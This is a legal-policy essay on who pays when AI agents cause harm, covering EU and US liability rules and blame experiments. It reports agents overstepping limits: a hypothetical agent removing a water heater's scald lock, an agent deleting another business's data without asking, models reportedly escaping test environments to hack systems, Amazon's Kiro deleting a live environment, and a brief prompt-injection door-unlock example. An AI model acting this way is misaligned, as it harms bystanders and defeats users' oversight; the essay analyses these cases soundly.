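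Disclosure also worries companies, especially in countries where litigants have had little access to each other's files. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns business clients that courts could order them to hand over messages from their in-house lawyers, which many member states do not treat as privileged. The *PLD implementation tracker* calls the disclosure duties and presumptions "particularly challenging" for German law.

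According to the Directive's recitals, manufacturers know far more than injured people about how their products work. Without access to that knowledge, a right to compensation would be worth little. A claimant must show that the claim is plausible before getting any documents. A court can presume a defect or causal link that is too difficult to prove, but only if the claimant shows that it is likely. Developers with good records also have a fair chance of rebutting the presumption.

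This answers the objection to disclosure better than the objection to vagueness. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", even though the directive generally forbids national deviations. Until courts settle what the phrase means, a developer may face a different burden in Finland than in Germany.

### The same heater, the user and a visitor

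Suppose a user connects an agent to a smart water heater whose control is locked at 50°C. Guests are coming, so the user types, "Make sure we don't run out of hot water." The agent displays the prompt "Unlock heater control and apply new settings?" and the user clicks "Allow" without much thought. The agent raises the temperature to 75°C, although running the heater for longer would have been enough. Someone is then burned in the shower, leading to €20,000 in losses.

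The injured person must first prove that the agent was defective. A court could find that it was, because the public is entitled to expect software not to remove a protection against scalding without explaining the danger. Burns are a typical result of that defect, so the court would presume that the defect caused them. Article 13 then treats the two possible victims differently.

If the user is hurt, the court may reduce or reject the claim because of the user's own fault. The prompt mentioned unlocking the control, so the click is some evidence of carelessness, though the prompt gave neither the new temperature nor a warning about burns. If the court set the user's share at 30%, the developer would pay €14,000.

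If a visitor is hurt, the user's click is the act of a third party, and Article 13 does not allow a court to reduce the developer's liability because that act contributed to the harm. The visitor never saw the prompt and was not careless, so the developer owes the full €20,000.

| | The user is hurt | The visitor is hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the click records | The injured person's | A third party's |
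| Possible reduction for the click | 30% | None |
| Developer pays the victim | €14,000 | €20,000 |

The developer may still be able to recover €6,000 from the user, because Article 13 leaves claims for contribution to national law. The intent record would then be evidence in a dispute between the developer and the user, after the visitor had been paid. In Florida, the visitor would receive only €14,000 from the developer and would have to pursue the user for the rest.

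The developer's terms of service cannot reduce either payment to the victim. Article 15 bars contracts from limiting or excluding liability to the injured person, so Anthropic's $120 cap for someone on a $20 plan would not apply, however clearly the user had accepted it. Article 15 does not obviously protect the user from an indemnity clause, because the user is not the injured person when the developer pays the visitor and then asks the user for reimbursement. The user would probably have to rely on the EU's separate rules against unfair terms in consumer contracts.

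If the prompt had warned that water at 75°C causes severe burns within seconds, a user who read it and clicked "Allow" could lose much more of their own claim. The warning might also help the developer defend against the visitor's claim, but only as evidence that the agent was not defective. If the activity log showed that the user had set the temperature by hand, the agent might not have caused the burns. An intent record can therefore affect whether the court finds defect and causation, but it cannot reduce the visitor's compensation once the court has found both.

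The same rule could produce odd results within families. If a parent clicks "Allow" and their child is scalded, the click is a third party's act and does not reduce the child's claim against the developer. If the child clicks "Allow" and the parent is scalded, the parent's claim may be reduced, because Article 13 also counts the fault of anyone for whom the injured person is responsible. National law would decide whether a young child can be at fault.

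Third parties include criminals. Suppose an attacker uses prompt injection to make the agent unlock the front door. If the agent was defective because it was too easy to manipulate, the attacker's role would not reduce the developer's liability for injuries during the burglary. Liability for stolen jewelry is less clear, because Article 6 covers "damage to, or destruction of" property and does not mention theft.

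The heater's manufacturer might also be liable if it had presented the agent as part of its product. Making it technically possible to connect an agent would not be enough. But the heater itself could be defective if the manufacturer should have expected people to connect agents to it and still let outside software remove the temperature limit.

### Which countries have adopted the rules

Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished transposing the directive into national law by late summer 2026, according to Reed Smith. Another twelve countries had draft legislation, seven had taken only initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

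Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed the new law in October, and the law applies from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). The Dutch government was still answering questions from the lower house on 3 September (*Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag*, 2026). The Swedish government's *En ny produktansvarslag* proposes a law that would take effect on 9 December.

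If Spain missed the deadline, a claimant there could not invoke Article 10 against a developer, because directives do not directly create obligations between private parties. Spanish courts would still have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the claimant might be able to seek compensation from the state for the delay.

National laws will also differ on liability for undiscoverable defects. The directive lets a manufacturer escape liability by proving that the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect while the product was under its control. Germany keeps this defense for most products, while Finland excludes it. A developer might invoke the defense when an agent misbehaves in a new way, but its case would be much weaker once researchers had published reports of similar failures.

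### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have helped people who sued over AI under national fault-based laws. For high-risk systems, courts could have ordered providers and users to disclose evidence even before a lawsuit began. If a claimant proved a relevant breach of duty, the court could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's output.

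These rules would have applied to any kind of harm that national law already compensated, so they could have covered some purely financial losses and cases of discrimination. They would not have guaranteed compensation for the wrong flights, because some countries, including Germany, generally do not compensate purely financial loss caused by negligence unless there is a contract.

The proposal would have applied the presumption to private users of AI only if they had materially interfered with the system's operating conditions, or had failed to set those conditions when required and able to do so. An intent record might have shown whether a user had done either. The presumption probably would not have applied to someone who had merely asked for more hot water, but it might have applied to someone who had disabled the agent's safety checks.

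The Product Liability Directive also leaves a gap for harm that agents cause during testing, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive and the case for a new European approach. The discussion follows incidents that raised the question of who is responsible for harm before commercial release.

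Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers disagree about whether to bring such rules back. A Green member rejected the idea that innovation should excuse harm: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The comparison is persuasive for injuries, but the Product Liability Directive already covers those. Supporters of a new law would have a stronger argument with examples like the wrong flights, where nobody is hurt and the customer may have no claim except under a contract the developer wrote.

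## American statutes and bills that turn on intent or autonomy

American legislators have begun to write liability rules specifically for AI, and these rules differ in how much they depend on the user's intent. Under some, the developer would be liable only if the user neither intended nor could have foreseen what the agent did, so a record of the user's intent could decide the claim. Others give the record almost no role. Of the rules discussed here, only California's AB 316 is in force.

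A variation on the water heater example makes them easier to compare. The user types the same instruction, "Make sure we don't run out of hot water," but this time the agent unlocks the control and sets the water to 75°C without asking. The water scalds a visitor, who loses $12,000 in medical bills and wages and could claim another $8,000 for pain.

### The defenses that AB 316 leaves open

California's governor signed AB 316 in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, gives her reasons for the bill, including cases in which AI had coaxed children into harming themselves. Under the new law, the State of California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm cannot argue that the AI "autonomously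 caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow.

AB 316 does not by itself make anyone liable, so the visitor would still have to prove that the developer was careless or the agent was defective. The developer could dispute causation, for instance with a log showing that someone had turned up the heater by hand, or argue that the accident was unforeseeable. Defendants may also present evidence of other people's comparative fault, according to a summary by AGORA, a database of AI laws.

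The statute bars developers from arguing that the agent, and not they, chose the temperature, but it still allows the similar foreseeability defense that no careful developer would have expected an agent to remove a scald lock. The success of that defense depends largely on how specific the foreseen event has to be. Yao discusses the view that failures of this general kind are foreseeable even when the particular failure is not. That view helps the visitor show that the developer had a duty to take care, but, as Yao points out, it does not settle how to divide fault between the developer and the user.

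The record of the user's intent becomes more valuable to the developer when fault is divided. A defendant who blamed the agent's autonomy did not need to accuse any human. AB 316 removes that argument, so a developer that wants to reduce its share of the fault has to show that somebody else was careless, and the user is the obvious candidate. It is too early to know whether developers will change tactics in this way.

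In the first version of the heater accident, they would have little success, because the user asked for something harmless and never saw the temperature. If the agent had instead displayed "Unlock heater and set water to 75°C?" and the user had clicked "Allow", a California jury might put the user's share of the fault at 30%. Each wrongdoer there is generally liable for all of the victim's financial losses but only for their own share of the pain and suffering. The developer would therefore owe the visitor $12,000 for financial losses plus 70% of the $8,000 for pain and suffering, or $17,600. It could then try to recover $3,600 from the user.

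If the visitor sued the user, the user could not blame the agent's autonomy either, but could still cite the instruction and the absence of any prompt as evidence that they took reasonable care.

### Rhode Island's test of what the user could anticipate

Rhode Island's S 358 would have gone much further than AB 316 by making developers liable without proof of carelessness. Senator Victoria Gu introduced it in February 2025, and Representative Lauren Carson sponsored the companion bill in the House. Under the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025), the House version, an injured person could recover from the developer if:

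- the injured person was not a user of the model
- the model caused the injury through conduct that would have been negligent, an intentional tort or a crime if a sane adult had done it
- neither the user nor any intermediary that modified the model intended that conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it

Intermediaries include companies that "scaffolded" the model, meaning they built software around it, as most deployers of agents do. The bill excludes defamation, so it would not have helped Shambaugh claim that the agent's article damaged his reputation.

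For torts that require a state of mind, courts would presume that the AI had the state of mind of a person acting the same way. If an agent copied a stranger's private files, for example, the stranger would not have to prove that software can intend anything. The developer could rebut the presumption, but not by arguing that AI has no mental states.

The developer would also have two defenses. It could prove that the agent met the standard of care for humans who perform the same function. Or it could prove a "capabilities failure", in which the agent performed worse than the user expected but did nothing that would have been wrongful in a human. Failing to find the cheapest heating tariff would be an example.

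The visitor has a good claim under this bill if the model was large enough for the bill to apply. A human caretaker who removed a scald lock without telling anyone would be negligent, and a user who asked for more hot water had no reason to expect the lock to be removed, so the developer would owe the full $20,000.

The visitor would probably have to prove the point about the user, because the bill makes it a condition of liability rather than a defense. The best evidence would be the user's instruction and the screen the user saw, which the developer normally has on file. But the user has a reason to help the visitor, because evidence that the user could have anticipated the accident would also support a negligence claim against the user.

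The bill is less clear about what the user has to anticipate. Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025) describes users who intend to cause harm or could have anticipated that their actions would cause it. But the condition in H 5224 concerns the AI's *conduct*, not the resulting harm. A user who approves "set water to 75°C" intends the conduct, even if they have no idea that water at that temperature scalds. Read literally, the condition would fail and the developer would escape strict liability. A court could prefer the sponsors' description, but a legislature that wanted that result would do better to use the word "harm" in the condition itself.

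S 358 did not pass. BillTrack50's *RI S0358* (2025) shows that a Senate committee recommended holding it for further study in March 2025 and lists it as dead from 20 June. Carson introduced its successor, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026), with three colleagues in February 2026. A House committee also recommended further study for that bill on 26 March, the last action BillTrack50 (2026) records.

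| | S 358 and H 5224 (2025) | H 8052 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Models that cost more than $100 million to train, and versions of them | Any AI system |
| Who can claim | Non-users | Anyone injured |
| What defeats strict liability | The user or an intermediary intended the conduct or could have anticipated it | The user or an intermediary intended the conduct or caused it through negligence |
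| What the developer's defenses defeat | Strict liability under the bill | All liability, including under existing law |

The change from anticipation to negligence helps injured people. Suppose a user knows that the agent sets a wrong temperature about once in 100,000 requests and reasonably decides to use it anyway. That user could have anticipated the error, so the 2025 bill might have protected the developer. But using the agent was not negligent, so the developer would be liable under the 2026 bill.

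The 2026 bill is stricter than the first in other respects, but its change to the defenses favors defendants. An agent might be as careful as an ordinary human assistant and still lack a simple confirmation step that would have prevented the accident. Under the kind of law that applied in *Benavides*, the missing step could be a design defect. Under H 8052, proof that the agent met the human standard would defeat that claim as well. The bill's defenses still refer to a "covered model", a term it no longer defines.

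### Weil's argument for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, supported the 2025 bill in the sponsors' announcement. He argued that developers of powerful but poorly controlled AI are risking harm to innocent people and that "current laws don't always hold them accountable". Existing law can hold a malicious or careless user liable. If the user was neither, the victim has to prove that the developer was negligent, usually by identifying a precaution it should have taken.

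That is difficult because nobody yet knows how to make an agent reliably safe. A developer can follow every accepted practice and still release a product that hurts someone, and negligence law then leaves the victim with the loss. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI makes a similar argument about SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have made developers liable only if they failed to take the precautions listed in the statute. The commentary objects that legislators do not know which precautions will be sufficient, whereas a developer that bears the risk of harm has a reason to keep looking for better ones. Such a developer would also have a reason to delay a release it could not make safe enough.

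In a 2024 paper, Weil made a broader proposal for catastrophic risks, with two elements that the Rhode Island bills lack. It would impose strict liability on the development of advanced AI by treating it as an abnormally dangerous activity, as the law already treats blasting. It would also allow punitive damages after smaller accidents that reveal a risk of disasters too large for any company to pay for or insure.

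TechNet (2026), an association of technology companies, opposed H 8052 and argued that liability "regardless of the degree of care" removes the incentive to invest in safety. This seems wrong, because a company that pays for every accident saves money each time it prevents one, and the defense based on human standards rewards care directly. A better objection is that much of an agent's benefit goes to users and the public, so a developer that has to pay for the harm but cannot charge for all of the benefit might withhold a worthwhile product.

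TechNet is more persuasive about open-source models. H 8052 defines a developer as anyone who trains or fine-tunes a model, and it sets no minimum size. A student who published a model for free could be liable years later for an accident in an application they had never heard of, if neither the user nor the company that built the application was negligent. The 2025 bill's cost threshold avoided most of this problem.

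The association also calls the presumption about mental states an "unworkable legal fiction", because AI systems have no intent or knowledge. But the presumption does not require them to have either. It uses a hypothetical person's state of mind to determine which kinds of behavior the law should treat as intentional, and courts already do something similar for companies.

TechNet's last main complaint is that general-purpose models have no established human standard of care. The bill refers only to the function the AI was performing at the time, so a court would not have to find one standard for the entire model. A court can compare an agent that adjusts a water heater with a careful caretaker, but it would have more difficulty with tasks no human performs, such as monitoring 10,000 accounts at once.

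### Misuse and waivers under the AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2937), which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would create a federal product liability claim for AI. A developer could be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, breach of an express promise about the product, or selling an AI system in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. The last ground imposes strict liability and covers reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as proper use.

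The Act defines a product's design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not avoid a design claim by showing that it never planned what the agent did. A claimant alleging careless design would normally have to identify a reasonable alternative, such as a confirmation step before the agent unlocks a safety control.

The Act's definition of harm includes financial and reputational injury. This definition would help people whose claims the economic loss rule now blocks, including the colleague whose passport leaked in the Lisbon example. Shambaugh could also claim a harm the Act recognizes, though he would still have to prove a defect or a lack of care.

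The bill defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates an AI system for their own purposes or for someone else, so a person who uses an agent at home is a deployer. That person takes on a developer's liability only by substantially modifying the system or intentionally misusing it contrary to its intended use, so using it as the developer intended does not make them liable as a developer.

Clicking "Allow" on a step the agent proposed would hardly ever meet that test. The developer designed the prompt and expected users to answer it, so even a careless approval is an intended use. The record would matter much more if it showed the user telling the agent to scald someone. The bill does not specify whether a careless click can reduce what the visitor recovers from the developer, and a court might apply state rules on comparative fault to decide.

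A user can still end up paying for a developer's mistake. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the bill allows a court to hold the deployer liable to the same extent as the developer. Congress may have had businesses in mind, but the definition of a deployer includes individuals. If the heater agent came from a foreign company with no American assets, the visitor could claim the full $20,000 from the user. The user would then have a right to reimbursement from a company that American courts could not force to pay. An intent record showing that the user did everything right would not help. The bill reduces this risk by requiring foreign developers to appoint a representative in the United States to receive legal documents, but they may still have no money there.

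A deployer who has not modified or misused the system can ask to be dismissed from a lawsuit under the Act if the developer is before the court and able to pay.

Section 201 would bar developers and deployers from using contract terms that waive rights, rule out a court or procedure, or "unreasonably" limit liability for harm the Act covers. OpenAI's arbitration clause would probably be unenforceable in such cases. Anthropic's $120 cap for a user on a $20 plan might be too, depending on what courts consider an unreasonable limit. The section does not mention indemnity clauses, so Anthropic could still argue that its terms let it recover the visitor's damages from the user.

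Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, that would also move AI regulation towards product liability. Senator Blackburn's office published the draft, which repeats the section headings on developers, deployers and waivers from Durbin and Hawley's AI LEAD Act. The approach could therefore survive even if their bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

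### Whose intention the SAFE AI Act means

The SAFE AI Act is a bipartisan proposal to regulate the most advanced models. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced an outline on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) summarizes the proposal's liability rule as holding developers liable for "unintended actions their models take against third-parties", but does not identify whose intention counts.

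If the relevant intent is the developer's, the rule is very broad. Developers almost never intend their agents to injure strangers, so they would be liable even when a user had deliberately ordered the harm. For example, if a criminal told an agent to break into a hospital's computers, the developer would be liable because it had not intended the break-in. A record of the user's intent would be irrelevant to the developer's liability.

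If the relevant intent is the user's, the rule resembles Rhode Island's but is stricter for developers, because it does not mention what the user could have anticipated. A user who carelessly overlooked an obvious risk did not intend the result, so the developer would remain liable. A direct order from the user would relieve the developer of liability, and both sides would dispute what the record shows.

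A third reading requires that neither of them intended the action. This usually gives the same result as the second, because developers rarely intend harm. It seems the most plausible reading for a rule about accidents, but sponsors who want it should write it into the bill.

The incidents that prompted the bill do not resolve the ambiguity. In announcing the outline, Jacobs referred to models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". A developer testing its own model is also the user, so all three readings lead to the same answer in that case, but they differ when a customer gives the instructions.

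The word "actions" is ambiguous in the same way as "conduct" in Rhode Island. In the second version of the heater accident, the user intended to set the water to 75°C but did not intend to burn anybody. The approval would protect the developer if "unintended" describes the action, but the developer would be liable in both versions if it describes the consequences.

Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes a bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy that would make both the developers and the operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents. Under such a rule, evidence against the operator would not by itself clear the developer.

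### Protection for developers that disclose

The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act would protect some developers from civil liability if they publish enough about their models. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced it on 12 June 2025. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no co-sponsors or later action. The bill remains pending until this Congress ends but has little prospect of passing.

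According to VentureBeat, developers would have to disclose the training data, evaluation methods, performance, intended uses and limitations of their models. They would also have to publish known failures and the instructions that shape the model's behavior, but could withhold trade secrets if they justified this in writing. They would have 30 days to update the documents after releasing a new version or discovering a flaw. A developer that missed the deadline or acted recklessly would lose the protection.

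The protection applies only when a professional uses the AI. A lawyer who filed a brief with invented court opinions, as in *Mata v. Avianca*, would remain liable to clients, while a developer that had disclosed the problem could be immune. This would hold even if the professional had not approved the particular mistake. The loss would shift to the professional mainly because of the developer's published warnings, not the user's instructions.

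This makes sense when a doctor can assess a suggested treatment, but less sense when an agent completes 50 steps before the doctor sees anything. It would not affect the water heater case, because the user is a private individual.

At the other extreme, the Future of Life Institute (2026), an organization concerned with risks from advanced technology, published a model bill for states in July. It would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, but it does not cover smaller harms such as a single burn. Victims would not have to prove "negligence, defect, or absence of human control", so a record showing that a user had been in control would not defeat the claim. According to the institute's one-page summary, the bill would also void contracts that force others to indemnify a developer.

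### The heater accident under each rule

The table applies to a model that meets any size requirement and a visitor who can prove what each rule requires. The second column covers the version in which the user saw the proposed temperature and clicked "Allow".

| Rule | No approval of 75°C | The user approved 75°C |
|---|---|---|
| AB 316 and other California law | Developer owes $20,000 | Developer owes $17,600 if the user's share of the fault is 30% |
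| Rhode Island, 2025 bill | Developer owes $20,000 without proof of carelessness | No strict liability if "conduct" means setting the temperature |
| Rhode Island, 2026 bill | Same | Same, but the developer's two defenses would also defeat other claims |
| AI LEAD Act | Developer owes $20,000 | Developer is still liable, possibly for less because of the careless click |
| SAFE AI Act, developer's intention | Developer is liable | Developer is liable |
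| SAFE AI Act, user's intention | Developer is liable | Developer is not liable if "unintended" describes the action |
| RISE Act | No protection for the developer | No protection for the developer |

The approval matters most under the Rhode Island bills and the version of the SAFE AI Act that depends on the user's intention. A California jury can adjust for a poor approval prompt by assigning the user 5% of the fault instead of 30%. The Rhode Island bills don't divide fault this way, so a single click could remove the developer's strict liability for the whole $20,000. The visitor could still sue for negligence or a design defect, but would have to prove things that strict liability was meant to make unnecessary to prove.

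The visitor might also have no claim against the user, who intended to set the temperature but was not careless if they reasonably trusted the agent's suggestion. The bill would then recreate the gap its sponsors wanted to close, in which neither the user nor the developer is provably at fault.

It would also give developers a reason to collect as many approvals as possible. Most of Anthropic's testers approved an obviously dangerous command, so a developer could expect useful records from many users who did not understand the danger. One remedy would be to keep the developer strictly liable unless the user intended the harm itself or had enough information to anticipate it. A prompt that mentioned only the temperature would then probably not be enough, but a warning of severe burns within seconds might be.

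## Experiments on delegation and blame

Rules that depend on a user's intent require evidence of that intent, and the evidence depends partly on how the user instructed the agent. Researchers have tested how people behave when they can have a machine cheat for them, and whom others blame when a machine causes harm. The results give some reason to distrust both users who give vague instructions and companies that blame their users.

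### How the interface changes what people ask for

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, gave people a small incentive to lie. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned 1 cent for reporting a one, 2 cents for a two, and so on up to 6 cents. In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. The second study, with 801 people, made delegation optional and got nearly identical results. About half of those offered a program used it.

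| How participants gave the instruction | Honest participants | What a record of it would contain |
|---|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | About 95% | The false numbers |
| They wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% | An explicit order, such as "if 1, report 6" |
| They chose one of three data sets to train the program | About 50% | The choice of data set |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% | The position of the dial |

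The figure for the dial probably overstates the dishonesty, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. People who picked at random would have chosen it 14% of the time. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into categories.

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's discomfort with seeing themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes "if 1, report 6" has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can have the machine misreport without telling it to. The developer who designs the interface therefore partly determines whether a bad intention is written down. An agent whose only control was a "maximize savings" button would produce the same record for an honest user and for one who hoped it would cheat. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it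 easier for people to claim they did not know how the machine would interpret their instructions.

Most users of today's agents type their instructions. In a third study, 390 people did the same, and 25% said they had asked for some cheating, about the same share as with explicit rules. Independent raters who read the instructions put the figure at 40%. One participant, quoted in Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025), told the agent to do what it thought was right, then added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". A court using such an instruction as evidence would have to decide whether the user was hinting that the agent should cheat or only joking.

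A vague instruction is therefore weak evidence of innocence when the user stands to gain from the vagueness. Yao's view that endorsing a goal does not mean approving the agent's methods is reasonable for a user who wants a cheap flight, but less convincing for a landlord who tells an agent to "get the rent up, I don't need the details".

### Blame when a person and a machine both err

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, asked people about scenarios in which one driver steered a car and a second monitored the first and could intervene. Either driver could be a human or a machine, and the car always killed a pedestrian. The figures below are from the 2018 preprint; the final version appeared in 2020.

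When only one driver made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. But when the driver who was steering failed to avoid the pedestrian and the one monitoring failed to step in, participants rated the human's blame and causal responsibility higher than the machine's, by 17 points in the first study and 13 in the second. A machine that was steering was rated 57 if a human was monitoring it and 68 if another machine was, although it had made the same mistake. A third study, in which the car had to hit either one person or five, found no significant difference between human and machine.

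Awad and colleagues worry that juries will underreact to faults in the automated part of a car. The *Benavides* jury did assign twice as much fault to the driver as to Tesla, but it had heard weeks of evidence about the driver, so the verdict doesn't show that jurors were biased.

An approval prompt may put the user of an agent in a position similar to that of the monitoring driver. Clicking "Allow" makes a user who had only set a goal look like a supervisor who missed a mistake. If the results for cars carry over to agents, a prompt could shift blame from the software to the user even when it doesn't help the user see the mistake. The participants in these studies judged drivers, not people who click on prompts, so this is only a prediction.

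### Blame among users, agents and developers

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told British and American participants about an AI that hacked hundreds of bank accounts after a conversation with its user. Participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so they could blame one party without excusing another.

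| What happened | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user ordered the AI to make money by hacking a bank | 87 | 47 | Not in the story |
| The user asked for money, and the AI chose to hack | 50 | 74 | Not in the story |
| The AI chose both the goal and the method | 49 | 73 | Not in the story |
| The user ordered the hack, and the developer had released the AI despite knowing it could suggest such attacks | 88 | 49 | 78 |
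| The user asked for money, and the developer had skipped safety tests | 36 | 68 | 82 |

The user received about 37 points more blame for ordering the hack than for just asking for money, a very large effect (1.36 standard deviations). Some of the difference may come from the wording, because the researchers described the user who ordered the hack as "malicious", at least in the later stories.

Blame on the user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 36 when a careless developer was added. This user had gone grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised, although the developer expected users to watch it continuously. Participants seem to have given that expectation little weight. However, the two ratings came from separate groups, and the difference was barely statistically significant. Participants also blamed users as much when the AI chose its own goal as when users had asked it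 for money, which is odd. People may assign a user some blame just for being involved.

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each. In one case, two business owners share a server. One of them gives an agent the password and asks it to fix his restaurant's slow website. The agent finds the server full and deletes the other owner's business data without asking, which costs that owner $100,000. The company behind the agent could easily have designed it to ask for consent.

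The mock jurors first divided fault among the victim, the user, the company and the AI, and 36% of them gave the AI a share in at least one of their two cases. The researchers then told all the jurors that an AI cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In a case about a leaked manuscript, one juror first assigned 10% to the victim, 35% to the user, 40% to the company and 15% to the AI. The second time, the juror assigned 25% to the victim, 45% to the user and 30% to the company. If each defendant paid only its own share of a $100,000 loss, the company would owe $30,000. It would have owed $55,000 if the AI's 15% had been added to the company's original 40%.

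When the AI was taken off the list, some of its share went to the user or the victim in 73% of the answers that had blamed it. Part of this shift is arithmetic, because the other parties' percentages tend to rise when one party is removed. In 27% of the answers, the user or victim received more than a proportional increase would explain. Some of those changes may have been second thoughts, which can't be ruled out because no comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list.

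One juror in the server case gave the agent 65% of the fault because it deleted the data "without checking with anyone first", and saw no reason to blame the company separately. But the company had decided how the agent worked, including whether it would check. If other jurors think this way, a missing confirmation step may count against the developer less than Yao's proposed standard assumes.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting victims collect the whole award from any company or user who was careless with generative AI. Victims would then lose less when jurors shift blame from the company to the user. But a user with savings could have to pay the company's share too, then pursue the company to recover it.

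None of these experiments varied whether the user had approved the harmful step. The agent in the server case never asked for approval, and the user in Carro and Lagnado's strongest case ordered the crime, which is very different from clicking to approve a step the agent proposed. A direct test would keep the agent and the harm the same and vary only the approval prompt, comparing no prompt, a vague one and a specific warning. Participants in all of these studies answered alone after reading a short text, whereas jurors hear arguments and deliberate.

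### What a signature adds without control or knowledge

Even a perfect experiment would show only whom people blame, not whether they are right to. Since Aristotle, philosophers have usually held someone morally responsible for a harm only if they had control over what happened and knew enough to understand what they were doing. A signature may be evidence that a user met both conditions, but signing does not itself give the user control or knowledge.

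A signature or click can oblige the user to pay, as with the $380 flight to Lisbon, without making the user blameworthy. Asking for a signature also gives the user some control, because they can refuse, but that control is little use if they cannot tell the one harmful request from 40 harmless ones. The user who clicked "Allow once" could have opened the file and noticed the colleague's passport, but had no practical way to check whether the booking site stored documents safely. The click is therefore a reason to blame the user for sending the wrong file, but hardly for the site's poor security.

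Ignorance does not always excuse people. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is still to blame for the earlier decision to drink and drive, which philosophers call "tracing". A user who reads a warning and turns off every approval prompt to save time is in a similar position. But the developer also made earlier choices, usually with more information. If its own tests show that most people approve dangerous commands, blame can be traced to its decision to rely on approvals.

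### The moral crumple zone and Amazon's Kiro outage

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, a person working with it can take the blame despite having had limited control over it. This protects the system's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made the accident much worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But they had no direct reading of the cooling water in a key tank, and other instruments misled them. Managers had also ignored a recurring blockage that set off the accident. Early news reports still focused on the operators. Elish accepts that they made mistakes but objects to treating them as the whole explanation.

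Amazon Web Services had an outage in December 2025 after engineers let the company's own coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system that customers used. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report summarized by The Standard.

Amazon blamed the 13-hour AWS outage on "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

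Amazon has a point about permissions, since an engineer with the same access could have deleted the same environment by hand, and tighter access would have stopped either the engineer or the agent. But the permissions don't explain why the agent chose to delete it. "User error" also fits poorly with the remedy, because Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, a rule an individual engineer could not have imposed on the company. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* notes that the tools reportedly had an operator's permissions and no such review beforehand. The company had also set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week and was tracking adoption, according to the Financial Times' *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (2026).

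The case partly fits Elish's description. The explanation protected the reputation of a product Amazon sells and directed attention to the nearest human. But Amazon was the developer, the deployer and the engineer's employer, so the explanation did not move any legal liability outside the company. There are no reports that Amazon punished the engineer. An outside customer who used Kiro in the same way might have fared worse, because "user error" would have been an argument for making that customer bear the loss.

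The approval record could help here, but Amazon did not say in its statement whether anyone approved the deletion. If the engineer clicked "yes" to a prompt that mentioned deleting the environment, Amazon's account would be much stronger. If the engineer's settings let Kiro act without asking, it would matter who chose those settings and what they had been told.

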